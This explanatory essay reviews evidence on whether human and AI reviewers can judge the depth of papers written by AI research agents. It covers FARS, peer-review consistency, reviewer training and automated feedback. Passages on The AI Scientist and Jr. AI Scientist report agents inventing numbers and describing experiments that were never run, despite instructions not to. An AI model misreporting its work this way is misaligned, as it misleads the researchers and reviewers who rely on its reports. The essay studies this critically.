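Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers involved more human work. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. About seven were accepted, compared with the eleven that would have matched their share of submissions, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Papers in which AI did more than half the work at every stage made up similar shares of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

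A 2026 test in accounting had similar results. Ciconte, Rozario and Urcan found AI-drafted papers polished but not ready for a top journal, according to a summary by Lu, Luo and Yu. Agents can do better when people check their work. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper that researchers produced with an agent, verified thoroughly and edited before submission. The artificial-life conference ALIFE accepted the paper as a main talk. The team submitted only this paper, so its acceptance doesn't show how often the approach works.

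### Ideas before and after the experiments

Experts are easier to impress with a plan than with finished research. In an earlier study, specialists in language processing rated research ideas from a language model above ideas from other specialists, especially for novelty. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the model's ideas also led to better research. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 24 from the model and 19 from people, to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could adjust details such as the datasets but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

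The table shows the average scores out of 10. Before the experiments, "effectiveness" meant how well reviewers expected the idea to work.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 ideas, that lead could be due to chance. People wrote all the papers and spent similar effort on them, so the larger drop must come mainly from the ideas.

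Reviewers of the plans had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method worked. They also noticed problems that the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and results that might not generalise.

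Some AI ideas also required more work than anyone could do in three months. Six of them called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, to evaluate a model's output. Reviewers had liked one of these plans partly because it used human judges, but the researchers had to use automatic scoring instead. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Perhaps the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas, or perhaps disappointing results led the second group to score everything lower. The study can't separate these explanations. It also covers only ideas for new ways to prompt language models, and the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long surpassed. Still, the study is a warning for Registered Reports, which depend on reviewers' judgment of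 a plan.

### Borrowed ideas

Reviewers can recognise an old idea only if they know the earlier work or go looking for it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to search for the source. The 50 documents were ten papers by The AI Scientist, four example proposals that Si's group had published from its earlier study, and 36 new proposals generated with that group's code. The experts gave a document a 5 if its method matched an earlier one step by step, and a 4 if it took a significant part from two or three papers without credit.

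Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the source papers' authors, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Another six documents had scores of 4 or 5 that were not confirmed, partly because some authors could not be reached. The experts thought only two documents were completely original. The confirmed cases included two of the four example proposals and three of the ten papers by The AI Scientist. Every proposal with a score of 5 had passed the system's own automated check for similar work.

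The 24% doesn't show that language models borrow more than people do, because the experts did not search human-written proposals with the same suspicion and might have found borrowing there too. Reviewers' judgments also depend heavily on their instructions. Experts who only scored proposals for novelty rated the model's ideas above people's, while experts who searched for sources found that many proposals from the same system were not new.

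In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested an early version of The AI Scientist on research into software that recommends films. It labelled as novel all 12 ideas it considered. One was micro-batching, a well-known technique in which a model is trained on small groups of examples. The researchers had supplied another two themselves, knowing that neither was entirely new. Anyone who works in the field could have recognised these ideas without a literature search, but a combination of ideas from two or three little-known papers is much harder to recognise.

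### Faults behind the manuscript

Beel and colleagues also checked the system's experiments. They had asked it to find ways for recommendation software to use less energy. Coding errors stopped five of the 12 experiments from running. The other seven became manuscripts, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers.

A careful reader could have spotted many of the faults. The manuscripts had a median of five references, and one contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Another described an algorithm as energy-efficient because it trained in 115 seconds instead of 116, although it used more memory. Beel and colleagues compared the work to that of a student rushing to meet a deadline and expected reputable journals and conferences to reject it.

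One fault was harder to diagnose. The system set out to test a method that saves energy by checking a model on fewer portions of the data. It should have tried two, three, four and five portions, but the code always used two and never reran the standard method for comparison. The new method came out more accurate. A specialist would know that the method can only save energy, not improve accuracy, but would need the code to find out what went wrong.

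The early system ran on GPT-4o. Later systems make fewer obvious mistakes, but some hidden ones remain. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found papers that described additional experiments nobody had run, even though the writing agent had explicit instructions not to invent results. These usually appeared in the ablations or the analysis, where human reviewers might not notice them. *ScientistOne* (2026) checked the main scores in papers from four other systems, and the share it could reproduce ranged from five in 12 to 11 in 12.

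A paper can also be shallow in a way that its code wouldn't reveal. In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) had language models write several complete papers about the same finding, each with a different theory to explain it. They did this for 95 signals in company accounts that predict share returns, the ones that passed strict tests out of more than 30,000 candidates. According to their project page, the models wrote four papers for each signal. One explained the pattern by how slowly information spreads among investors, two used theories based on production or consumption, and in the fourth the models could use any theory.

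An expert who received only one of these papers would see a theory that fits the data and has references to support it. An expert who saw all four would realise that the data had not tested any of the theories, because the models had chosen each one after the result was known. Researchers call this HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known"), and people did it long before language models. Penn State reports that Velikov worries about AI changing the scale of the practice.

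### Deep results from AI

Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025 and let the software choose its own questions. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved a problem that mathematicians had worked on for 80 years. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat sheet. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The number of pairs in such a grid grows barely faster than n. More precisely, he conjectured that for any ε > 0, the maximum number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

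The model disproved this. OpenAI describes an infinite family of arrangements with a "polynomial improvement" over the grid, meaning at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues published a shorter and somewhat more general version. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes two of them. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Daniel Litt wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself".

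Some experts had reservations about how much mathematicians could learn from the model's counterexample. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several thought a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer, because it would probably have required new insights that help with other problems. The model used known tools, and Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians. But a proof can be deep without new tools. Mathematicians already had these tools but didn't see that they would solve the problem, so combining them was evidently not routine.

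Theoretical computer science has similar examples. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects a network. In a linear-time algorithm, the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that they credited AI with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), about a related problem, presents an algorithm whose first version was discovered by Claude Opus 5.5. The authors simplified and checked the algorithm and wrote the paper. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) presents an approach whose main ideas its authors developed in discussions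 with GPT-6 Astra.

We can't judge the quality of a typical AI-produced proof from these successes, because people usually publish the attempts that worked, while FARS released everything it finished. The spanning-tree papers also aren't fully agent-written, since people checked the ideas and did much of the writing. But AI supplied central ideas in every case, so an editor who assumes machine-made work is shallow will sometimes be badly wrong.

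### Why a proof is easier to assess than an experiment

Reviewers can check a proof line by line, but an experiment takes place outside the paper. They can't tell from the sentence "accuracy rose by 0.4 points" whether the code ran the right comparison.

Failed attempts also matter less in mathematics than in experiments. If a model finds a valid proof on its thousandth try, the proof is as good as one it found on the first. But if an agent tests 1,000 useless signals, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, about 50 will look like discoveries. The agent can write a convincing paper about any of them, so a reviewer needs to know how many signals the agent tested.

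A famous problem's history also helps reviewers judge depth and significance. Erdős had offered a prize for settling the unit distance problem, so reviewers already knew that the answer would interest mathematicians. Eighty years of failed attempts showed that routine methods were not enough. FARS chose its own questions, and its reviewers had no such history.

That advantage disappears when an agent also chooses the theorem. It can prove any number of theorems that nobody needs, and checking the proofs won't show which ones matter. Checking can also be slow. Software can check a proof if someone writes it in a formal language, but otherwise a journal needs reviewers who know the mathematics it uses, which for the unit distance proof included ideas from distant parts of the field.

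### Which kinds of shallowness experts catch

Experts are good at noticing thin evidence, such as too few datasets, comparisons with weak rival methods or too much made of a tiny gain, because it is visible in the paper. The FARS reviewers were also more confident in their harshest ratings, with an average confidence of 4.30 out of 5 when they gave a paper 0 and 3.46 when they gave it a 6. Confident reviewers can be wrong, as the urologists showed, but for three-quarters of the papers with more than one review, the ratings were at most one step apart.

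Expert readers are worse at recognising a weak idea before anyone has tried it, and at recognising a borrowed one unless they search for the source. Reading more carefully won't help them much in detecting experiments that never took place or a theory that the author chose after seeing the data, because the manuscript can look the same either way.

It is less clear whether experts notice when a sound paper answers a trivial question. The FARS reviewers gave low marks for contribution, but 57% of the reviews praised the paper's motivation and only 9% criticised it. Perhaps the questions were worthwhile and the low marks reflected weak experiments. Or perhaps the questions didn't matter much, but the system's persuasive introductions convinced reviewers that they did. Finding out would require giving experts equally well-executed papers on important and trivial questions, each with an equally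 persuasive introduction, which none of these studies did.

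## Can reviewers judge depth reliably, and does training help?

The FARS reviewers usually gave the same paper similar marks, but most of those papers were weak. People may find it easier to agree that a paper is weak than to agree which of several competent papers adds most to knowledge. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested how far its reviewers agree. Both times, the organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees.

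*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment, which covered 882 papers. Neither committee knew about the other. The table shows their decisions and counts as rejected the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews.

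| | Other committee accepted | Other committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| One committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, and the 2014 result was similar. The overall disagreement rate is lower because both committees rejected most submissions.

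### How to read the NeurIPS experiments

The reviewers did better than chance. If the committees had accepted the same share of papers by lottery, each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. The committees were also fairly consistent about weak papers, since a paper that one rejected had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. They agreed least about the best work. One committee picked 29 papers for a talk or other special billing, the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

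Some of the disagreement is harmless. The organisers asked the area chairs of the disputed papers to look at the other committee's reviews, and in 48% of the answers the chairs called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In more serious disputes, the committees sometimes valued the contribution differently, and sometimes one of them had found a wrong proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

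Reviewers often notice different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the published reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals into individual criticisms. A second human reviewer of the same paper raised only about a quarter of the first reviewer's criticisms.

An accept-or-reject decision depends on soundness and writing as well as contribution, so the experiments don't directly show how well reviewers judge contribution. The 2014 review form gives better evidence because, besides an overall quality score from 1 to 10, it asked whether the work could have a major impact on part of the field or was merely incremental. The two committees' average quality scores had a correlation of 0.55, but the correlation for the impact question was only 0.27. Part of the difference is probably because a two-option question gives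 less information than a ten-point score, but reviewers still found it hard to agree on which papers might matter.

Cortes and Lawrence also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, quality scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Reviewers' answers about impact did slightly better (0.16), and the best predictor was reviewers' confidence (0.25). They suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that these papers also attract more citations. If so, a language model that makes every paper read clearly could make reviewers more confident without giving them better reasons to be.

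For rejected papers, quality scores did correlate with citations (0.22), and Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because the committees had already removed most of the low-scoring papers from the accepted group, so its scores varied less and were bound to predict citations less well. Citations measure popularity as well as depth.

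Greater agreement among reviewers would not prove that they were judging better. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Similarly, if fluent prose impressed every reviewer equally, the committees would agree more often while accepting more shallow papers.

Both experiments took place before agents could write papers. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from ICLR 2017 to 2025 to simulate how often a second committee would have made a different decision. The estimates were around 20–25%, with no robust trend over those years. The method somewhat underestimates disagreement. When Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9%, compared with an actual figure of 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision. Reviewers don't seem to have become much less consistent since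 language models arrived, though they could all have become worse at judging contribution in the same way.

### Do reviewers dislike new ideas?

Reviewers might also share a bias against novelty, which adding more reviewers would not fix. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) tested this in a real competition for medical research grants. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 proposals to evaluate. A proposal counted as novel if it combined subject keywords that had rarely or never appeared together in the medical literature. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the faults.

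Journals seem to favour novel papers. In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (2022), Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues examined 20,538 submissions to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 to 47 journals from a physics publisher. They treated a paper as novel if its reference list included unusual combinations of journals. The acceptance rate was 6.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of submissions than for the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novel papers even when the reviewers' recommendations were the same. But papers with mostly conventional references had a larger advantage, about 16 points, so the journals seem to have preferred papers that added something new to mostly familiar work.

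Both findings could be right. A grant evaluator has to guess whether a strange idea will work, while a journal reviewer can look at the results. The journal study also compared papers that authors had chosen to submit, and authors who draw on distant fields may be better researchers.

Neither study measured depth. The opening section's example, a count of semicolons in chemistry articles, would probably look novel by either study's measure, because few papers combine chemistry with punctuation. An agent could produce any number of such combinations. A reviewer who learned to welcome unusual ideas would be fairer to some deep papers, but might also be more lenient with odd and trivial ones.

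### What training has achieved

Most training for reviewers is short. Willis, Cobey and colleagues (2023), in *Limited online training opportunities exist for scholarly peer reviewers*, found only 20 openly accessible courses and guides on reviewing manuscripts. Thirteen took less than an hour, and only four met the team's criteria for evidence-based training.

The best-known trial of reviewer training took place at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned its reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a clinical trial. The researchers then sent all the reviewers the same test papers. They had planted nine major errors in each paper, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments.

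The reviewers who used the self-taught package averaged 2.85 out of 5 for review quality, compared with 2.56 for the untrained group. The researchers thought this difference too small to matter to an editor, and it did not last. Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often, which was reasonable for papers with nine major errors. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* suggests that repeated sessions or a longer course might have an effect that lasts longer.

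Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* summarises a 2023 review of ten randomised trials, including this one. It reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of the nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. That is about one extra error for every two papers, and trained reviewers still missed most of the errors. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which reviewers found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none.

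All nine errors in the *BMJ* papers concerned soundness. The researchers did not plant a trivial question or a borrowed idea, so the trial can't show whether training helps reviewers notice either. None of the outcomes Cochrane looked for across the ten trials measures whether reviewers got better at judging novelty or significance.

In several trials, editors rated the reviews, and training the reviewers had little or no effect on these ratings. The standard rating form, the Review Quality Instrument, includes items on whether the reviewer discussed the importance of the question and the originality of the paper. But a reviewer can discuss originality at length and be wrong about it, and an editor who knows less about the subject may not notice.

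Adding a mentor to written guidance has not clearly improved reviews. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) randomly assigned new reviewers at an emergency-medicine journal, over four years, to receive written guidance alone or guidance plus a mentor. The mentor, a senior reviewer with a record of good reviews, discussed each of the newcomer's first three reviews with them. Mentoring did not improve the quality of the newcomers' later reviews.

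A newer study, *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026), had a more encouraging result. It evaluated an 18-week course for doctoral students in Berlin, with 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops in which students reviewed papers then under consideration at the *BMJ*. Eighty students also reviewed one paper alone before the course and another afterwards. Two *BMJ* editors rated each review without knowing whether it was written before or after the course, and the average rating rose by 0.36 on a five-point scale.

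The study had no control group, so the students may have improved partly because they had spent another few months on their doctorates. The editors also gave each review a single overall mark, which doesn't show whether the students had become better at judging contribution or only at writing reports that editors find useful. The students' confidence in reviewing rose much more than their marks did, from 2.5 to 3.9 out of 5.

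No trial appears to have tested whether training helps reviewers judge agent-written papers. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) proposes an online course that would teach reviewers to assess novelty and method and to identify AI-generated papers. Trainees could practise on sample papers and get comments from senior reviewers. This practice seems more promising than the lessons in identification, because recognising a machine's prose tells a reviewer little about the research. But to learn to recognise shallow work, trainees would need polished samples that differ widely in depth, with a good explanation of which are deep and which are shallow.

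### Checklists, forms and separate scores

Changing the review form takes less work than training thousands of reviewers, and the simplest change is a checklist. Cochrane found two trials, with 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers reminders to check items on a reporting checklist. The share of items that the papers reported adequately rose by about two percentage points, which could have been chance. Even a large effect would not have helped much with shallow papers, because an agent can easily report every item on a list.

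With a structured form, every reviewer answers the same questions. Mario Malički and Bahar Mehmani (2024) studied a nine-question form that the publisher Elsevier had introduced at 220 journals. They looked at 107 manuscripts, each with two reviews, from 23 of these journals. The two reviewers made the same recommendation 41% of the time, compared with 31% at the same journals in earlier years. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the form may have caused the increase.

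The reviewers agreed most often about the manuscript's structure and flow (72%), and least often about the statistics (52%) and whether the data supported the conclusions (53%). None of the nine questions directly addressed whether the work was new or important. A form like this can make reviewers cover the same topics but leave out novelty and importance, which matter most when a paper is polished but shallow.

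Separate scores at least show how reviewers rated a paper's contribution. After the 2014 experiment, Cortes and Lawrence proposed scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and agreeing in advance how to combine the scores, because one reviewer's overall score might mostly reflect rigour and another's originality. NeurIPS and ICML now use similar categories, so an area chair can see that a paper earned a 4 for presentation and a 1 for significance, which a middling overall score would hide.

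No trial seems to have shown that reviewers judge contribution better when they score it separately. The FARS reviewers marked presentation higher than contribution, so people can give the two different marks. But when the committees answered a separate question about impact in 2014, they agreed less about it than about overall quality. Separate scores probably help an editor understand a disagreement more than they help reviewers resolve it.

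Written guidelines may help too, though the evidence is limited. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) tested different guidelines on AI reviewers, and people might respond differently.

eLife's two verbal scales, for significance and strength of evidence, should in principle suit machine-written papers well. A paper can get "convincing" for its evidence and only "useful" for its findings, and neither scale rewards polish.

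But readers don't always understand the words as eLife intends. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people with graduate degrees to rate imaginary studies from 0 to 100, based only on phrases from these scales. Only 20% put the five significance terms in eLife's order, and 15% did so for the evidence terms. When the researchers used a plainer vocabulary of their own, the figures were 62% and 67%. The experiment didn't test whether the scales make eLife's reviewers better at recognising important findings.

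### Automated feedback at ICLR

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of a remedy, which took place at ICLR 2025. The team built a tool that used several language-model calls to compare each review with the paper and look for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The tool sent reviewers private suggestions, which they could ignore. The team designed it to improve points reviewers had already made, not to add new ones.

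The team randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and used another 22,364 as a control group. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received suggestions. The tool found nothing to improve in some of the others, and the rest failed its quality checks. The table compares all the selected reviews with the control group. For acceptance, it compares papers that had at least one selected review with papers that had none.

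| Outcome | Control | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to them | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The reviews and the discussions that followed became longer. The difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

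About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback edited their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 of the edited reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the edited version 89% of the time. The team had picked reviews where the reviewer followed most of the suggestions, so these were among the tool's better results. The edited versions were also typically longer, and length alone can raise a review's rating. At NeurIPS 2022, Alexander Goldberg and colleagues padded some reviews with uninformative text, and readers rated the padded versions higher than the originals. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) cites the same research as evidence that people who rate reviews are about as inconsistent and biased as people who review papers.

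Some edits did concern contribution. One reviewer had complained only that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. When the tool asked for more detail, the reviewer cited two earlier studies that had gone beyond that assumption, so the authors knew what to compare their result with. But reviewers adopted only 17.7% of the tool's suggestions, and nearly half of all its suggestions asked them to clarify concerns about methods.

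The averages could have stayed the same even if the feedback had changed reviewers' judgement, by making them harsher on shallow papers and kinder to deep ones. The reviewers' own accounts make this unlikely. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 people who had used the tool. Those who described their edits had mostly added explanations, clarified their wording or made their requests more concrete. One reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Experienced reviewers were less likely to edit anything. The survey probably attracted people who took the tool seriously, since 57% of respondents had edited their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial.

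The tool made reviews clearer and more useful to authors, as its makers intended. A tool that prompted reviewers to justify their significance scores might have a different effect.

### One abstract, reviewed twice

An invented example shows how a review can become more specific and still miss the main weakness. A conference receives a paper with this abstract:

> Bicycle-sharing schemes lose riders when stations run empty. Existing forecasts overlook how weather affects demand across neighbouring stations. We introduce StormGraph, which combines a graph neural network with hourly weather data. Across three cities, StormGraph reduces forecasting error by 4% relative to strong baselines, and ablations confirm the value of each component. These findings open new avenues for resilient urban mobility.

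A graph neural network is a model that here lets the forecast for one station draw on data from nearby stations. A busy reviewer reads the paper and writes:

> The paper addresses a timely problem and is clearly written. The ablations are welcome. But the authors test only three cities, and they should include more baselines and discuss how much compute the method needs. I rate it marginally above the acceptance threshold.

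This review would fit hundreds of other papers. Given feedback like ICLR's, the reviewer might ask for two more cities and a particular baseline. The authors or their agent could run those experiments in a day and resubmit a paper that looks stronger but has the same idea.

Suppose the reviewer starts again and answers four questions, using the paper and an hour of searching.

- What is the closest earlier work, and what exactly does this paper add? The reviewer finds a paper that used the same kind of network on the same three cities, without weather. Another paper had already added hourly weather to a similar model for taxis. The new paper moves that step from taxis to bicycles.
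- What would someone who knew those two papers have expected? Fewer people cycle in the rain, so weather data should improve the forecast a little. It did.
- What could anyone do differently if the result is right? The average error falls from 2.5 bicycles per station per hour to 2.4. It is hard to see how a tenth of a bicycle would change where a company sends its vans.
- What result would have made the contribution larger? The abstract begins with empty stations, but the paper averages its error over every hour, including quiet nights when no station runs out. If the model had predicted which stations would empty before a storm, operators could have used it.

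The second review might read:

> The method adds weather data to an existing bicycle model, as earlier work did for taxis. The gain is about 0.1 bicycles per station per hour, and the authors do not show that it would prevent any station from running empty. The experiments appear sound and the writing is excellent, but the contribution is small. I would reconsider if the authors could predict shortages that current models miss.

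The last sentence gives the authors something worth doing, unlike a request for another baseline. The editor can also check the review's main claim against two earlier papers.

The same questions would help the hospital team whose paper about sink drains was badly written, because the answers don't depend on the team's clumsy English. The closest earlier work assumed that the bacteria passed from patient to patient, so experts would not have expected the team's result. A hospital that accepted the result could start treating or replacing its drains.

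The questions can fail if the reviewer picks the wrong earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found borrowed ideas because they had instructions to look for them, but a reviewer with one free hour may miss an obscure source. Search tools can help. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes some that retrieve related papers and compare their contributions with the new paper's.

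Hindsight can also make a deep result look routine, because reviewers who know the answer may feel that they would have predicted it. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture used known tools, so a reviewer who asked only whether the parts were new would have underrated it. Reviewers can reduce this risk by writing down what they expect before they read the results. With a famous problem, they can also ask why nobody had put the parts together before.

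Nobody seems to have tested these four questions in a trial, and they could make reviewers harsher on every paper. A fair test would randomly assign reviewers either the usual form or the questions, and give everyone the same set of equally polished papers. Some would repeat a published idea in new words, and others would report deep results that few people had seen. To show that the questions work, reviewers using them would have to score the first kind lower without also scoring the second kind lower.

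## Can AI reviewers judge contribution?

Human reviewers agree only loosely about which papers matter, so an AI reviewer could help an editor without being especially good at judging contribution. Some people would instead have language models check soundness and leave contribution to experts, which makes sense only if models check soundness well and judge contribution badly. Lu, Luo and Yu, who argue for this division in finance and accounting, also ran the most direct test of it.

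### Finance papers followed for two years

Lu, Luo and Yu had GPT-4o referee papers from finance meetings held in 2024, then checked which ones the three leading finance journals had published within two years. The model's training data ended three months before the first meeting, so it could not have included the outcomes. A three-sentence prompt asked for a report, a recommendation, an overall score, and separate scores for originality, significance, correctness and exposition (how clear and well organised the paper is). The team had the model review each paper four times and averaged the results. The journals published 18 (6.5%) of the 276 papers in the main analysis.

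Papers with an overall score one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, after allowing for the authors' university, publication record and editorial posts. The team then looked at the separate scores and repeated the test with GPT-5, released in August 2025. The table converts the estimates into odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a score one standard deviation higher doubles the odds of publication, which would raise a typical paper's chance from 6.5% to about 12%. A ratio of 1 means that the score doesn't help predict publication.

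| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exposition | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Significance | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Originality | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both models' correctness scores predicted publication. GPT-4o's exposition scores did too, but the evidence was weaker for GPT-5's. Neither model's scores for originality or significance had a statistically significant effect. When the team gave GPT-4o a well-known guide for referees that stresses importance, its originality and significance scores still did not predict publication, and its overall score no longer did.

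With only 18 published papers, all these figures are rough. GPT-5's figure of 1.5 for significance is compatible with true values from about 0.8 to 2.6, so its significance score could be useless or as informative as its correctness score. Lu, Luo and Yu conclude that the newer model is no better than the older one at judging whether a paper matters, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The evidence against GPT-4o is better, because if its significance score had been as informative as its correctness score, the team would probably have detected it. They found a similar pattern in 41 accounting papers, but leading journals had published only five of those.

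Publication is also an imperfect measure of merit, since it depends on the same kind of human judgement that varied so much at NeurIPS. A model would get no credit for identifying important papers that editors missed. Conference committees had already selected every paper in the sample, so few can have been trivial. A model that cannot rank good finance papers by importance might still detect that the student's image classifier contributes little.

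The correctness score may also reflect how finished a draft was. The model read conference drafts, which journals then had two years to publish. A nearly finished draft would have looked clearer and more convincing, and would also have had a head start in review. If that explains part of the result, the scores will be less useful for agent-written papers, because nearly all of those look finished.

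### Individual criticisms

A review can be useful to an editor even if its score is not, because its criticisms may be right. Kim, Yoon and colleagues therefore ignored the scores and had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of the 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers, and the rest came from three AI reviewers that could open the supplementary files and code and search the web. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant enough that acting on it would improve the paper, and supported by enough evidence.

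| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The best human reviewers made fewer mistakes than the AI reviewers but more minor points. GPT-5.2's lead over them in the last column is unlikely to be due to chance, but Claude's and Gemini's leads could be. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, while people had no limit and averaged about nine. Kim and colleagues think the limit put the AI at a disadvantage, but it may have helped, because a reviewer limited to five points will leave out the typos. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human one for 48.6% of the papers.

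"Significant" here describes the criticism, and even a paper on a trivial question can have a significant fault, such as a missing control experiment. All 82 papers were eventually published in *Nature* or a sister journal, so the AI reviewers had few chances to notice a shallow paper. The results are good evidence that AI reviewers can find important faults in research, but not that they can tell when it is unimportant.

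The scientists' comments are more revealing about contribution. Their most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the laboratory where the experiment took place, keeps this material internal and doesn't expect authors to share it. In another 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that the paper contained something the AI had called missing. For example, Claude faulted a study of future air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation.

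The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the code (28). One admitted to not regularly reading code because it takes so long. Knowing what a field takes for granted is a large part of knowing what would be new or important to it, so these comments support the proposed division of labour fairly well.

Kim and colleagues also compared every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another reviewer of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two people. These figures exaggerate the difference because people's lists were longer. For example, if two people make nine points each and have three in common, 3 of the 81 pairs match, or 4%. If two AI reviewers make four points each and have three in common, 3 of the 16 pairs match, or 19%.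 In this example, the people share a third of their points and the AI reviewers share three-quarters. AI reviewers repeat each other much more than people do, but probably not seven times as much.

An AI reviewer made about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, about the same share as a second human did. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had made, and 82% of those were correct. A journal that replaced one of its three reviewers with an AI would therefore lose little variety. If it replaced all three, authors would get comments on most of the same parts of their paper, but only 46% of the same criticisms.

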